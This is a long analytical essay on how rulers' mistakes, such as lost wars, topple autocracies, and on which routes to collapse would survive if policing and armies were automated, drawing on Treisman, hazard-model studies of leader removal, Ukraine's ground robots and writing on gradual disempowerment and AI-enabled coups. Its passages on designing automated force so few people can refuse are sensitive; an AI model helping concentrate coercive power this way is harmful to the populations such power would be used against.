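# How rulers' blunders bring down regimes, and which of those routes would remain if coercion were automated

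## How a ruler's mistake can end a regime

An autocracy is a country whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through a fair election. Autocracies often fall after a failure the ruler brought on himself, such as a war he chose and lost, a famine his policies caused, or debts he could not pay. Political scientists study these episodes to explain how dictatorships end and, sometimes, how democracies begin. The prospect of police forces and armies made up largely of machines raises the practical question of whether such failures would still end regimes, because the behaviour of soldiers, officials and crowds did much to bring down past rulers.

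Argentina's military regime ended less than two years after its leader made a mistake. In 1982 General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta, invaded the British-held Falkland Islands, hoping to draw attention away from economic and human rights problems. He thought a British military response was close to impossible, but Britain sent a fleet and Argentina surrendered. Violent protests at home split the military and forced Galtieri to resign. His successor, General Bignone, saw no option except to withdraw the army from government. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, treats this as one case in a much larger pattern.

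### Basic terms

A blunder is a choice by the ruler that gives the regime a lower chance of survival than another feasible choice would have. Treisman later wrote in the magazine Asterisk that if one action has a 20 percent chance of saving the regime and another has a 10 percent chance, choosing the second is generally a mistake, even though the first would probably have failed too. A ruler who takes the best available gamble and loses has not blundered, and neither has one who gives up power to avoid bloodshed, because survival was not his goal.

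Treisman distinguishes mistakes of information, in which a ruler reasons well from false or vague beliefs, from mistakes of calculation, in which he has the facts but still picks the worse option. Galtieri made a mistake of information because he was wrong about Britain.

A lost war is not by itself a blunder, since fighting might have been the least bad choice. But after the surrender, an unlucky ruler faces the same dangers as a foolish one, because soldiers who mutiny do not first consider whether the decision to go to war was sensible at the time.

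Leader removal replaces the person at the top. Goemans (2008) notes in *Which Way Out?* that leaders can lose office through ill health, in a regular manner, or irregularly, as in a coup. Regime collapse also ends the rules and the group by which the country is governed. Greece experienced both a leader's removal and a regime's collapse within a year. In 1973, hardline officers overthrew the dictator Georgios Papadopoulos because they feared he might liberalize, and the military regime continued under Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis. The regime collapsed in 1974, when the top commanders pushed Ioannidis out and recalled a civilian politician, Konstantinos Karamanlis, to serve as prime minister.

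Two groups keep a ruler in power. The ruling coalition consists of the people whose support he needs to stay in office, typically senior officers and party chiefs, and sometimes business leaders or the clergy. The coercive core consists of the units and agencies he relies on as a last resort, such as a guard corps or the secret police. The same general may belong to both, but a ruler can lose his coalition while his guards keep obeying him, or the other way round.

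### The five channels

A channel is a route from the ruler's failure to the collapse of his regime. There are five:

- Defection, in which soldiers or officers refuse orders, desert or change sides. Greek commanders did this in July 1974, when Ioannidis ordered them to attack Turkey.
- Elite abandonment, in which members of the ruling coalition withdraw their support. After General Augusto Pinochet lost a plebiscite on his rule in Chile, he demanded a state of emergency, according to other members of his junta, and they refused.
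- Mass revolt, in which the population makes the country ungovernable or storms the seat of power. A Parisian crowd took the Tuileries Palace in 1848, and King Louis-Philippe fled to England.
- Foreign conquest, in which another state's army removes the regime or dictates what replaces it. Japan became a democracy under American occupation after losing the Second World War.
- Fiscal ruin, in which the regime can no longer pay the people who run and guard it. Treisman's *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020) gives a ruler's failure to pay his troops as one example of how he turns an army against himself.

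Regimes rarely collapse by only one route. In Argentina, street protests divided the officers, and those divisions then forced Galtieri out. In Greece, the prospect of a hopeless war led the military to defect, although no foreign army was near Athens.

### What a defeat does

Military defeat is the failure that most directly affects a regime's means of force. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, model leaders as deciding whether to fight or settle with their own survival in mind. A leader will concede more for peace the less his tenure depends on the outcome and the milder the consequences of losing office. Democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on the outcome, and they fare relatively well after losing office. Autocrats have more to lose on both counts, so they have a reason to hold out where a democrat would settle.

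Defeat in war can endanger an autocrat in two separate ways. The more obvious is that it weakens the forces he uses for repression. Troops die or are captured, the army loses equipment, and the remaining units may be too far away or too badly organized to put down an uprising in the capital.

The other effect is on what people expect each other to do. Many people who would like to see the ruler gone fear prison or execution if they act alone, so they will act only if they expect enough others to do the same. When a regime surrenders, everyone learns of it and knows that everyone else has too. Opponents then have grounds to think that others will join them, which can be enough to bring them out. The same can happen inside the regime. Treisman describes cascades in which previously loyal agents defect, and he suggests that a major mistake can undo the shared expectations that had kept everybody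 in line.

A regime can suffer either effect without the other. Romania in 1989 is a nearly pure case of the informational effect. State television broadcast a rally live, viewers heard the crowd boo Nicolae Ceaușescu, and within days rebels had overthrown and killed him, though his army had not lost a battle. Argentina is also closer to the informational case, since Treisman argues that failure discredited the generals and gives no weight to their battlefield losses. Conversely, a ruler might lose half his army on a distant frontier while the population at home does nothing because each person is sure that the neighbours will stay indoors.

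### How often mistakes were involved

Treisman's study is the most systematic attempt to count how often rulers' mistakes have helped end autocracies. He challenged theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately. In a well-known version by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich give the poor the vote to make a promise of redistribution believable and so prevent a revolution. Treisman suspected that many rulers had instead brought about democracy by mistake.

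He began with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that existing datasets count as democratization. He dropped 46 of them because he could find no democratic reform behind them, which left 270. Chile, for instance, had crossed one dataset's threshold in 1909 only because more men had learned to read and voting required literacy.

Scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman repeated his analysis under eight definitions. Two require a change of a certain size, such as a rise of six points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale, a standard rating of political regimes. Three require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half of adult men can vote. The other three require both. The definitions produce overlapping lists of between 51 and 183 episodes, so he reports his results as an average with a range around it.

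For each episode he wrote a synopsis, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, diaries, newspapers and diplomatic cables overall. He then asked whether any of ten types of mistake had contributed. To record one he had to name the better course the ruler could have taken. In his notation, M is the mistake, O the best feasible alternative, C everything else about the situation, and D democratization. A mistake then satisfies

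P(D | M, C) > P(D | O, C).

The mistake has to be a necessary part of some combination of circumstances that was enough to end the regime, even if the mistake alone was not.

Claims about what would have happened without a mistake can easily be wishful, and Treisman tried to limit this. He excluded roughly 7 percent of candidate mistakes because avoiding them might have required a different past. The appendix illustrates the rule with the First World War. One can imagine Franz Ferdinand taking another route through Sarajevo without changing anything else, but for German and Austrian commanders to have understood each other, they would have needed different educations and years of different dealings with each other. Treisman rated his confidence in each remaining judgment on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and his headline figures count only the top two ratings.

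The example Treisman works through in full is Greece in 1974. Ioannidis backed a nationalist coup in Cyprus, which provoked a Turkish invasion, and the day before the invasion he dismissed an American envoy who was seeking a way out of the crisis. Treisman graded this "very probably" a foreign policy failure that contributed to the junta's end. Ioannidis then told his service chiefs to attack Turkey on all fronts, though the army was in no condition to do so. Treisman graded this "very probably" as well, under alienating the army, and says Ioannidis could have agreed a plan with the generals first. The junta's killing of at least 34 people while crushing a student protest in 1973 got only a "maybe", because in the short run it led to one dictator being replaced by a harsher one.

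At least one mistake contributed in 74 percent of episodes, averaged over the eight definitions (range 67 to 85 percent). In 23 percent, rulers appeared to choose democracy deliberately, with no such mistake behind the choice. In the remaining 3 percent, they lost power before any reform without having made a clear error. Half of the episodes had two or more mistakes, so the shares for the ten types add up to far more than 74 percent.

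| Type of mistake | Average share of episodes (%) | Range across definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26 | 19–30 |
| Repression that backfired | 22 | 16–29 |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22 | 19–27 |
| Major domestic policy failure | 18 | 15–23 |
| Major foreign policy failure | 17 | 14–25 |
| Splitting the civilian elite | 15 | 12–22 |
| Refusing a concession that would have helped | 13 | 9–15 |
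| Failing to repress or monitor opponents | 12 | 10–15 |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10 | 8–12 |
| Handing power to a secret reformer or a weak defender | 8 | 7–12 |

The overall figure is robust to most of Treisman's checks. It rises to 81 percent in the cases with the best sources and falls to 71 percent when he counts only mistakes made within three years of the regime change. Before 1927, rulers most often made mistakes in foreign or domestic policy or failed to conciliate opponents at home. Later rulers more often antagonized their own armed forces, provoked a backlash by firing on a crowd, or misjudged an election.

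These findings rest on one scholar's reading of history, so the check by a second coder matters. A research assistant classified 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing Treisman's results. Treisman and the assistant each found mistakes in 12 of the 14, but they disagreed on two cases, which the appendix reports as agreement of 0.86. Agreement was also 0.86 on alienating the army, 0.79 on foreign policy failure, and only 0.50 on splitting the civilian elite. The assistant found more mistakes than Treisman in the last two categories, which suggests that Treisman did not exaggerate. But 14 cases are few, and because the assistant worked from the same sources, the check cannot reveal bias in how Treisman chose them.

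The larger limit, which Treisman states himself, is that he looked only at cases that ended in democratization. His 26 percent is the share of democratizations in which the ruler had alienated his enforcers, not the chance that a ruler who alienates his enforcers will fall. The figure could be the same whether one in two such rulers fell or one in fifty, because the sample excludes those who survived. It also excludes those whose fall brought in another dictatorship, so the case list has no entry for Russia in 1917 or Iran in 1979. Treisman conjectures that a country's underlying conditions determine how much damage an error does. A misstep at most changes the leader where only authoritarian rule is sustainable, but it can bring down the existing system where either democracy or authoritarian rule could take hold.

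His ten types also sort mistakes by what the ruler did, rather than by how the regime then fell. He classes the Falklands War as a foreign policy failure, but Britain never invaded the Argentine mainland, and it was protesters and divided officers who did the damage. He classes unpaid troops under alienating the army, though the trouble began in the state's finances. To learn what a regime with machine soldiers would still have to fear, one has to trace what happened after each mistake and determine, for each of the five channels, whether the damage came from people who refused orders, left their posts, went on strike or changed sides, or would have happened even if everyone had kept cooperating.

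## How to test whether a route to collapse needs human cooperation

Suppose a regime has just lost a war. A crowd fills the main square of the capital, and the ruler orders a regiment to clear it. The regiment refuses. Officers elsewhere hear about the refusal and keep their own men in barracks, and the ruler, who now has nobody to send, boards a plane. Each event in this story is a link, meaning a step that must happen for the next one to follow. One can write out any of the five channels as a chain of links and then ask the same questions about each of them:

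1. Who must act, or refuse to act, for this link to happen?
2. Could a machine do that person's job?
3. If so, who commands the machine?
4. Does automation close the link, narrow it or leave it open?

Automation closes a link when machines do the job and nobody except the ruler can stop them. It narrows a link when some people could still refuse, but far fewer than before. A link stays open when it never depended on the regime's own people cooperating, or when machines cannot do the work those people do.

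In the regiment example, the route to collapse requires soldiers to refuse orders. Machines could replace the soldiers if they could drive a crowd out of a square. If three officers in a control room direct the machines, the route depends on three people refusing instead of several hundred, and the verdict is "narrowed". If the ruler directs the machines himself and nobody can countermand him, the verdict is "closed".

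The questions fit the crowd less neatly, because a machine cannot take a protester's place. When a link is something outsiders do, the second question applies to the people whose job is to stop them, which here means the regiment again. A foreign army advancing on the capital is different, because it does not need anyone inside the regime to disobey. That link is therefore open, although machines might defend the city better or worse than soldiers would.

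A regime falls by a given route only if every step in it happens, so blocking one step blocks the route unless something else can replace that step. For example, a crowd with no soldiers to win over might still surround the control room or persuade the technicians inside to go home.

Closing one route to collapse can also shift the crisis to another. If Ioannidis had commanded machines in 1974, they would presumably have attacked Turkey as ordered, and the Greek junta would then have had to survive a war it was likely to lose.

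### A cascade among ten units

Defection is hard to judge one soldier at a time, because soldiers, like protesters, are more willing to act when they expect others to join them. A small example shows what happens when machines replace some of these people. It follows the approach the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not.

A hypothetical regime has ten units of equal strength and falls once six defect. Each commander has a threshold, the number of other units that must defect before he will. Before the war the thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Nearly all the commanders would join a mutiny that had gone far enough, but none will start one, so the regime survives.

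The ruler then blunders into a defeat, which lowers every threshold by one. The most disaffected commander now has a threshold of 0 and defects without waiting for anyone else. That one defection is enough for the commander with threshold 1 to defect, two are enough for the commander with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have defected.

Let F(n) be the number of human commanders with a threshold of n or lower. If n units have defected, F(n) will have defected after the next round, and the cascade stops at the first n for which F(n) = n. Before the war F(0) = 0, so the cascade never starts. After the defeat F(n) = n + 1 for every n from 0 to 9, so one more commander is always ready to defect.

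If a machine that never defects replaces the unit with threshold k, the commanders with lower thresholds still defect, which makes k defectors. The next human commander is waiting for k + 1, so the cascade stops. Automating any one of the six units with thresholds 0 to 5 therefore saves the regime, but automating one of the other four does not.

| Arrangement | Units that defect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
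| Ten human units before the defeat (thresholds 1 to 10) | 0 | Regime survives |
| Ten human units after the defeat (thresholds 0 to 9) | 10 | Regime falls |
| Machine replaces the unit with threshold 3 | 3 | Regime survives |
| Machine replaces the unit with threshold 7 | 7 | Regime falls |
| One operator runs all ten units | 0 or 10 | Depends on the operator |

A single machine has such a large effect here because the thresholds are evenly spaced, so each defection is needed to trigger the next. If the thresholds instead came in pairs, with two commanders at 0, two at 1 and so on up to 4, automating any one unit would not save the regime, because the other nine would still defect. A ruler who does not know his commanders' thresholds can be certain of surviving only if he automates five units, since the remaining five cannot produce the six defections needed to topple him. However, the example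 also understates what machines could do, because its machines only stay at their posts. Machines that fired on mutineers would probably raise the thresholds of everyone still deciding.

The last arrangement in the table puts all ten units under one operator. If the ruler picks him from the ten original commanders, only the man with threshold 0 will refuse, because nobody else is left to defect first. Nine of the ten possible choices therefore save the regime, although the same ten men commanding separately would have brought it down. A ruler who can tell which of them is loyal will do better. But if he chooses wrongly, he loses all ten units at once, with no early defections to warn him.

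The operator is a pivotal person, someone whose refusal, alone or together with a few others, would stop the regime from using force. The number of pivotal people depends on how the ruler sets up the system. If two operators must both approve any use of force, either can block it, but if each can act alone, both have to refuse. A ruler worried about mutiny will prefer the second design, though it also lets either operator turn the machines on him.

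### From cameras to a fully automated regime

Automated coercion means that machines do the surveillance, policing and fighting, and that few people are in a position to refuse an order. Countries can go a longer or shorter way towards it, and the verdict on a link may change as they do. A rough scale has four levels:

- Machine-aided surveillance, in which software picks people out and officers decide what to do about them.
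- Remotely operated weapons, in which a person steers the machine and fires its weapon from a distance.
- Autonomous units under human command, in which machines find their own way and may select their own targets, while people set the mission.
- The fully automated regime, in which machines also do the administration, production and repair on which coercion rests.

Police systems mostly belong to the lowest level. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, using sources examined mostly in July and August 2025. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur population. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but it flags people for detention using fairly simple rules. Moscow introduced a face-recognition system called Sfera so that metro passengers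 could pay for their journeys. As of 2022, it had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and their operators have wide discretion over how to use it.

In all three places a person still has to make the arrest and could refuse, but the systems can still harm a regime's opponents. Many Muscovites who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, before any demonstration had begun. Surveillance of this sort can disrupt an early step toward collapse, the gathering of a crowd, so soldiers may never receive the order they would have refused.

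The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence for the middle of the scale. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), the retired Australian general Mick Ryan describes it as the first generation of robotic ground combat, with a mixture of remotely controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January, and the vast majority were supply runs (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026).

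The armed robots are mostly remotely operated weapons. One of the best known, the Droid TW 12.7, carries a heavy machine gun and uses AI to recognise and track targets. A soldier controls it from a tablet (BGR, *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, 2026). Its makers trained the targeting system on real combat footage, and it can detect soldiers more than 600 metres away. The machine already does part of the gunner's job, but a soldier still controls it, and that control is the part of the job that matters most for defection.

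In November 2026 soldiers from Ukraine's National Guard reported that a ground robot had driven almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission without anyone steering it. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) adds that the soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D model of it. The robot took over little besides the driving, since the crew stayed on the job and was free to watch for mines and Russian drones, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*.

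Flying weapons are closer to being autonomous units. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Russia's V2U munitions identify targets without a human operator and that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can continue an attack after losing radio contact. It also mentions a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. Such weapons can strike without anyone watching, though a person still decides when and where to launch them.

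China is harder to place on the scale because its strength lies in manufacturing and its army has not fought a war since 1979. According to Vision of Humanity, China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States, and Chinese firms held almost 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. China is also training robots for combat in dedicated centres. These figures suggest that it could equip a machine army sooner than most countries, but they are not evidence that it has one. Its well-documented system in Xinjiang is machine-aided surveillance rather than a machine army.

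No country is close to having a fully automated regime. Stanford researchers cited by Vision of Humanity found that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. Even in Ukraine, where commanders have strong reason to keep medics away from the front, ground robots carry out at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News.

### Does automation replace loyalty?

Researchers who expect automation to free rulers from their people usually begin with the security forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how humans could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without a sudden AI takeover. It points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security apparatus, which has given those people power over the government. If a ruler antagonizes his forces, or does too much harm to the population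 they come from, they can overthrow him or stand aside while others do it. Whole organisations or single individuals can also refuse particular orders.

They argue that AI would weaken all of these checks. It would also make surveillance wider and more accurate, so a state might predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government. They compare the result to oil states, where rulers funded by oil instead of taxes have less need to keep their citizens content.

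This argument describes mechanisms but does not measure how much any of them has already changed. It is also conditional, because Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems do not form independent power bases or challenge authority "if successfully controlled". The argument therefore assumes a favourable answer to the third question of the link test, about who commands the machine. That question is central to the research group Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups.

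von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. He reviewed explanations of why elites had given ordinary people political rights and asked which of them would survive automation. One explanation is that rulers needed mass armies and offered the vote in return for military service. If machines do most of the fighting, rulers no longer need to make that trade. He also expects AI to make repression cheaper and coups less likely.

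In his review, he discusses the link between conscription and voting rights at some length but offers little argument for the claim about coups. He deliberately leaves revolutions aside and concentrates on transitions that leaders initiated or helped along, so the review explains why rulers conceded power better than how they lost it. He also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He accepts that autonomous weapons may spread to non-state groups within two decades, which would give rulers a new reason to appease the public.

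*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. It compares this to the older practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. One commenter replies that holding territory takes more than obedient enforcers, because no number of robots could protect a country's mines from a truly hostile population unless the regime were willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. Another commenter calls this willingness the crux, and that seems right. Human soldiers' reluctance to carry out a massacre has limited what rulers could order, so a ruler with machines would have an option that many earlier rulers lacked. That doesn't settle whether he would use it or whether he could still run an economy afterwards.

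The most developed objection comes from the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks military automation increases the need for people. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which in his usage includes recognising an image or filling in a missing word. It does not supply judgment, by which he means ranking the possible outcomes. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, because decisions require them as well.

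Companies can meet these needs because commerce is relatively stable and produces a lot of data. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes his methods, and people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could make the programme's software reliable before a real attack, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to navy ships to make them. Lindsay concludes that relying on AI even for mundane military tasks will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less".

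Events in Ukraine since then partly support his view. He predicted that logistics would suit automation better than combat, and supply runs make up most of the robots' work. Commanders there also complain less about a shortage of robots than about a lack of support for using them. In UNIAN's *Не нові дрони, а сервіс* ("Not new drones but service", 2026), a platoon commander says his unit received 40 to 50 different models, of which only one was ready to use on delivery. He wants operator training, communications, maintenance and repair. Automation can also be reversed. Ukraine claims that its attacks on Russian ground robots have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again, though Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own count is lower.

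Other parts of Lindsay's argument now look weaker. He dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction and thought fully autonomous robot armies might be impossible. Ukraine's robots are far from being a fully autonomous army, but they do more of the fighting than one would expect from his views. One Ukrainian commander estimates that his unit alone has carried out more than 100 strike operations with ground robots in recent months, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*.

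Lindsay concedes that AI is well suited to censorship, surveillance and internal security, where the state controls the setting and has plenty of data. A ruler facing his own population is therefore in a much better position to automate than one facing a foreign army. But Lindsay thinks this also depends on the regime agreeing internally about what its survival requires, and a disastrous mistake is likely to destroy that agreement. After a lost war, for example, the people who decide whom the system should watch may no longer agree on whether the danger comes from the students, the generals or the ruler himself.

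Lindsay's objection and the claim it opposes are also more compatible than they seem. He is right that automated forces need many people, but a force can need many people without any one of them being able to stop it. An army with ten thousand technicians, for example, may be able to replace any one of them by the next morning. To refute Kulveit and colleagues, he would have to show that the people the machines depend on could stop the regime from using force, and that they would be about as likely to do so as soldiers have been.

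### Who can still refuse

A common error is to count machines instead of the people whose refusal could stop them. The 31,398 missions that Ukrainian robots completed in October are a good measure of how much work robots do, but not of how many people could have stopped those missions. Two hundred machines leave two hundred people who might refuse if each machine has its own operator, but only one if a single operator controls them all.

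The same goes for the largest robot assault reported so far. Russian channels claimed that 28 ground robots armed with grenade launchers or explosives attacked near Lyman in the autumn of 2026, and that Russian drones drove them off. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) says that neither the number nor the outcome is confirmed. It also describes the crew such an attack needs. The operators see only what a low-mounted camera shows, a reconnaissance drone gives them a view from above, and the team has to keep control of the vehicles despite interference. If the Russian claim is true, the attack may have depended on dozens of people. How easily they could have prevented it depends on how many of them would have had to refuse and how quickly their commander could have replaced them.

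A remotely operated weapon still needs human cooperation, and overlooking this is another error. Ukraine's defence ministry defines a typical ground-robot system as a vehicle together with a control station, a signal relay and communications equipment, according to Focus' *Без единого пехотинца* ("Without a single infantryman"). When the vehicle is under remote control, somebody at that station can stop operating it. Replacing a rifleman with such a weapon therefore moves the possibility of refusal from the rifleman to the operator.

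Moving operators away from the robot does change how likely they are to refuse. The head of research at DevDroid, which makes the Droid TW 12.7, told TechRadar that an operator can sit in safety 50 kilometres from the robot and swap with a colleague when he needs a rest. This protects soldiers' lives, but it would also let a commander replace a reluctant operator with the next man on the shift. Distance may also make operators less reluctant. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University who studies military technology, warns in the same article that operating weapons remotely risks lowering the threshold for using force. But an operator in a control room is not under fire and has less reason to fear the crowd, so he may find it easier to hesitate. Nobody has yet observed a regime ordering remote operators to fire on its own capital, so any judgment about how these effects would balance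 is a guess.

A person can also keep the formal power to refuse but lose most of the practical ability to use it. The Israeli military has said that analysts verified the targets that its Lavender system recommended in Gaza. But according to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each one, to check that the target was male. They could have rejected any target, but in 20 seconds they had little chance of finding a reason to.

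## How often lost wars remove autocrats, by type of regime

Since the early 1990s, political scientists have studied how often autocrats lose office after losing a war. Their findings concern rulers with human armies and provide a baseline for judging what automation would change. One of their main estimates is that defeat roughly doubles an autocrat's risk of losing office, though many defeated autocrats still stay in power. Researchers disagree about which autocrats face the extra risk, and that disagreement matters more for judging the effects of automation than the average risk does.

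### The first studies

In 1992, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller published an early study of countries that fought international wars between 1816 and 1975. They found that governments that lost were more likely than those that won to suffer a violent change of regime afterwards.

In 1995 Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson studied individual leaders rather than regimes and found that going to war put leaders at risk of losing power. Defeat and heavy losses raised that risk under every type of government. Long experience in office gave authoritarian leaders some protection, more than it gave democratic leaders. Authoritarian leaders also tended to go to war later in their time in power, and they chose wars with a higher risk of defeat than democrats did.

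That last finding complicates all the later estimates. Leaders partly choose their wars, so the autocrats who lost wars are not a random sample of autocrats. A ruler who knows that defeat would end his rule has good reason to stay at peace, and those who fight and lose may include an unusual number who expected to survive losing. The estimates may therefore understate how likely defeat would be to remove a ruler who avoided war because he feared losing.

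### What a hazard model measures

Debs and Goemans tested their theory of war and leaders' survival on 9,424 observations of 1,860 leaders who held office between 1919 and 2003. They used a Cox hazard model, a standard tool in medical research for comparing how long patients survive.

The hazard is the risk that a leader who has lasted until now will lose office in the next short stretch of time. Whenever a leader falls, the model compares him with the others who had lasted equally long and were still in power. If the leaders who fall have lost a war more often than the leaders who stay, the model attributes a higher hazard to defeat. In symbols,

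h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(βx),

where t is time in office, h₀(t) is the hazard of a leader without the characteristic in question, x is 1 for a leader who has lost a war and 0 for one who has not, and β is the coefficient that the model estimates. Other characteristics enter in the same way.

Debs and Goemans estimate a coefficient of 0.843 (standard error 0.357) for a nondemocratic leader's defeat in war, which means defeat multiplies the hazard of losing office by exp(0.843), or about 2.3. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a small increase to a very large one.

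The multiplier has no meaning for a particular ruler until the analyst supplies his ordinary risk. If p is the chance that he would have lost office in a given year anyway, the chance after a defeat is

1 − (1 − p)^2.3.

A ruler with a 10 percent yearly risk of losing office therefore has a yearly risk of about 22 percent after losing a war. This is slightly less than 2.3 times 10 percent because a ruler can lose office only once, and the gap grows as the ordinary risk rises.

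| Ordinary yearly risk of losing office (%) | Risk after defeat (%) | Range from the 95 percent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 6–21 |
| 10 | 22 | 11–39 |
| 20 | 40 | 23–65 |

The ordinary risks in this table are only illustrations. An analyst should estimate the ordinary risk from the ruler's own circumstances, including how long he has ruled and how his predecessors left office, because that estimate affects the answer about as much as the defeat does.

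### What happens to defeated leaders

Leaving office is more dangerous for autocrats than for democratic leaders. In Debs and Goemans's data, 41 percent of nondemocratic leaders went into exile, were jailed or were killed after leaving office, compared with 7 percent of democratic leaders.

In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans separated the risk of regular removal, after which a leader can expect a safe retirement, from the risk of forcible removal, after which he can expect death, exile or prison. They built on their 2004 work, which used a Cox model that allows for each country's unmeasured tendency to lose leaders more or less often than its other characteristics would predict. This keeps a country with a coup every few years from distorting the estimated effect of defeat.

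Their online appendix also has a simple count of what happened to leaders, both democratic and autocratic, in the first year after a war.

| Fate in the first year after a war | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in power | 40 | 49 | 25 |
| Natural death | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left office safely | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Exile | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Jail | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Killed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 49 |

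Leaving natural deaths aside, 22 of the 49 defeated leaders were out of office within a year, compared with 5 of the 45 winners. Nineteen of those 22 went into exile or to jail. Of the 25 defeated leaders counted in the second year, 4 left safely and only 1 went into exile. Most of the danger to a defeated ruler seems to come in the first year, though the second-year numbers are small.

In the first year, 45 percent of the losers fell, about double the 22 percent in the worked example. The 45 percent is a raw count that does not adjust for how insecure each leader was before the war, or separate leaders overthrown by their own people from any deposed by the victors. The 22 percent comes from a hazard estimate that makes some of these adjustments, but it is of little use for a single case unless the analyst starts from the right ordinary risk of losing power. For an autocrat about whom an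 analyst knows nothing else, between one in five and one in two seems a reasonable starting range for the first year, with much lower odds after that.

### Autocracies compared with other regimes

Chiozza and Goemans ran their model separately for four types of regime. "Mixed regimes" lie between full autocracy and democracy. The multipliers below come from their coefficients for defeat in war, converted as before.

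| Type of regime | Multiplier for forcible removal | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 39 | 13–119 |
| Mixed regime | 12 | 4–32 |
| Parliamentary democracy | 43 | 3–560 |
| Presidential democracy | 17 | 1–270 |

The multiplier of 39 is compatible with Debs and Goemans's 2.3 because it applies to a much rarer event. Their figure covers any loss of office, while this one covers only forcible removal. If an autocrat has a 1 percent chance of forcible removal in an ordinary year, a 39-fold hazard raises that to about 32 percent after a defeat, with an interval of 12 to 70 percent.

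Rarity also explains the large figure for parliamentary democracies, where almost nobody removes a prime minister by force. Chiozza and Goemans had so few cases in democracies that they used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards zero, and the intervals are still very wide. Even the difference between autocracies and mixed regimes may be due to chance, because their intervals overlap. The table is good evidence that defeat makes forcible removal far more likely, but it doesn't reliably show which type of regime defeat endangers most.

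For autocrats, losing an international crisis that stopped short of full war multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by about 7. Winning a war did not reliably make them safer. Among nondemocratic leaders more broadly, defeat multiplied the hazard by about 13 whether the economy was growing or shrinking, so these figures give no support to the idea that a good economy protects a ruler after a defeat.

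Chiozza and Goemans also tested whether the effect of defeat changes with a leader's time in office, and found no sign that it does for forcible removal in autocracies. This is compatible with Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson's finding that experience protects autocrats, because a long-serving dictator may start from a lower risk than a new one and still see it rise by the same proportion when he loses a war.

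### Who started the war, and who can remove him

Studies disagree about which types of autocrat are endangered by losing a war, and averages over all autocrats don't show this. Debs and Goemans compared civilian dictators, military dictators and monarchs, and found no systematic difference in how strongly a war's outcome affected their hold on office.

In a 2012 article and a 2014 book, the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted autocrats differently, by whether a group of insiders, such as a party leadership or a council of officers, could hold them to account. She calls a regime with such a group a "machine" if the insiders are civilians and a "junta" if they are soldiers. A civilian ruler without one is a "boss" and a military ruler without one is a "strongman". Bosses and strongmen started more international conflicts than machines did. She argues that this was partly because they had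 less to fear from losing, since they had filled the army, the party and the secret police with people who depended on them personally.

Responsibility for the war may matter too. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader culpable if he was in charge when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A general who overthrows the president in the third year of a war and then signs the surrender would normally not be culpable, but the president's chosen heir would be. Croco found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose but spare non-culpable leaders who do. Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve a favourable outcome, perhaps because they have more to gain from holding out. Slides on leader culpability from the National Academies describe a data set of 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders.

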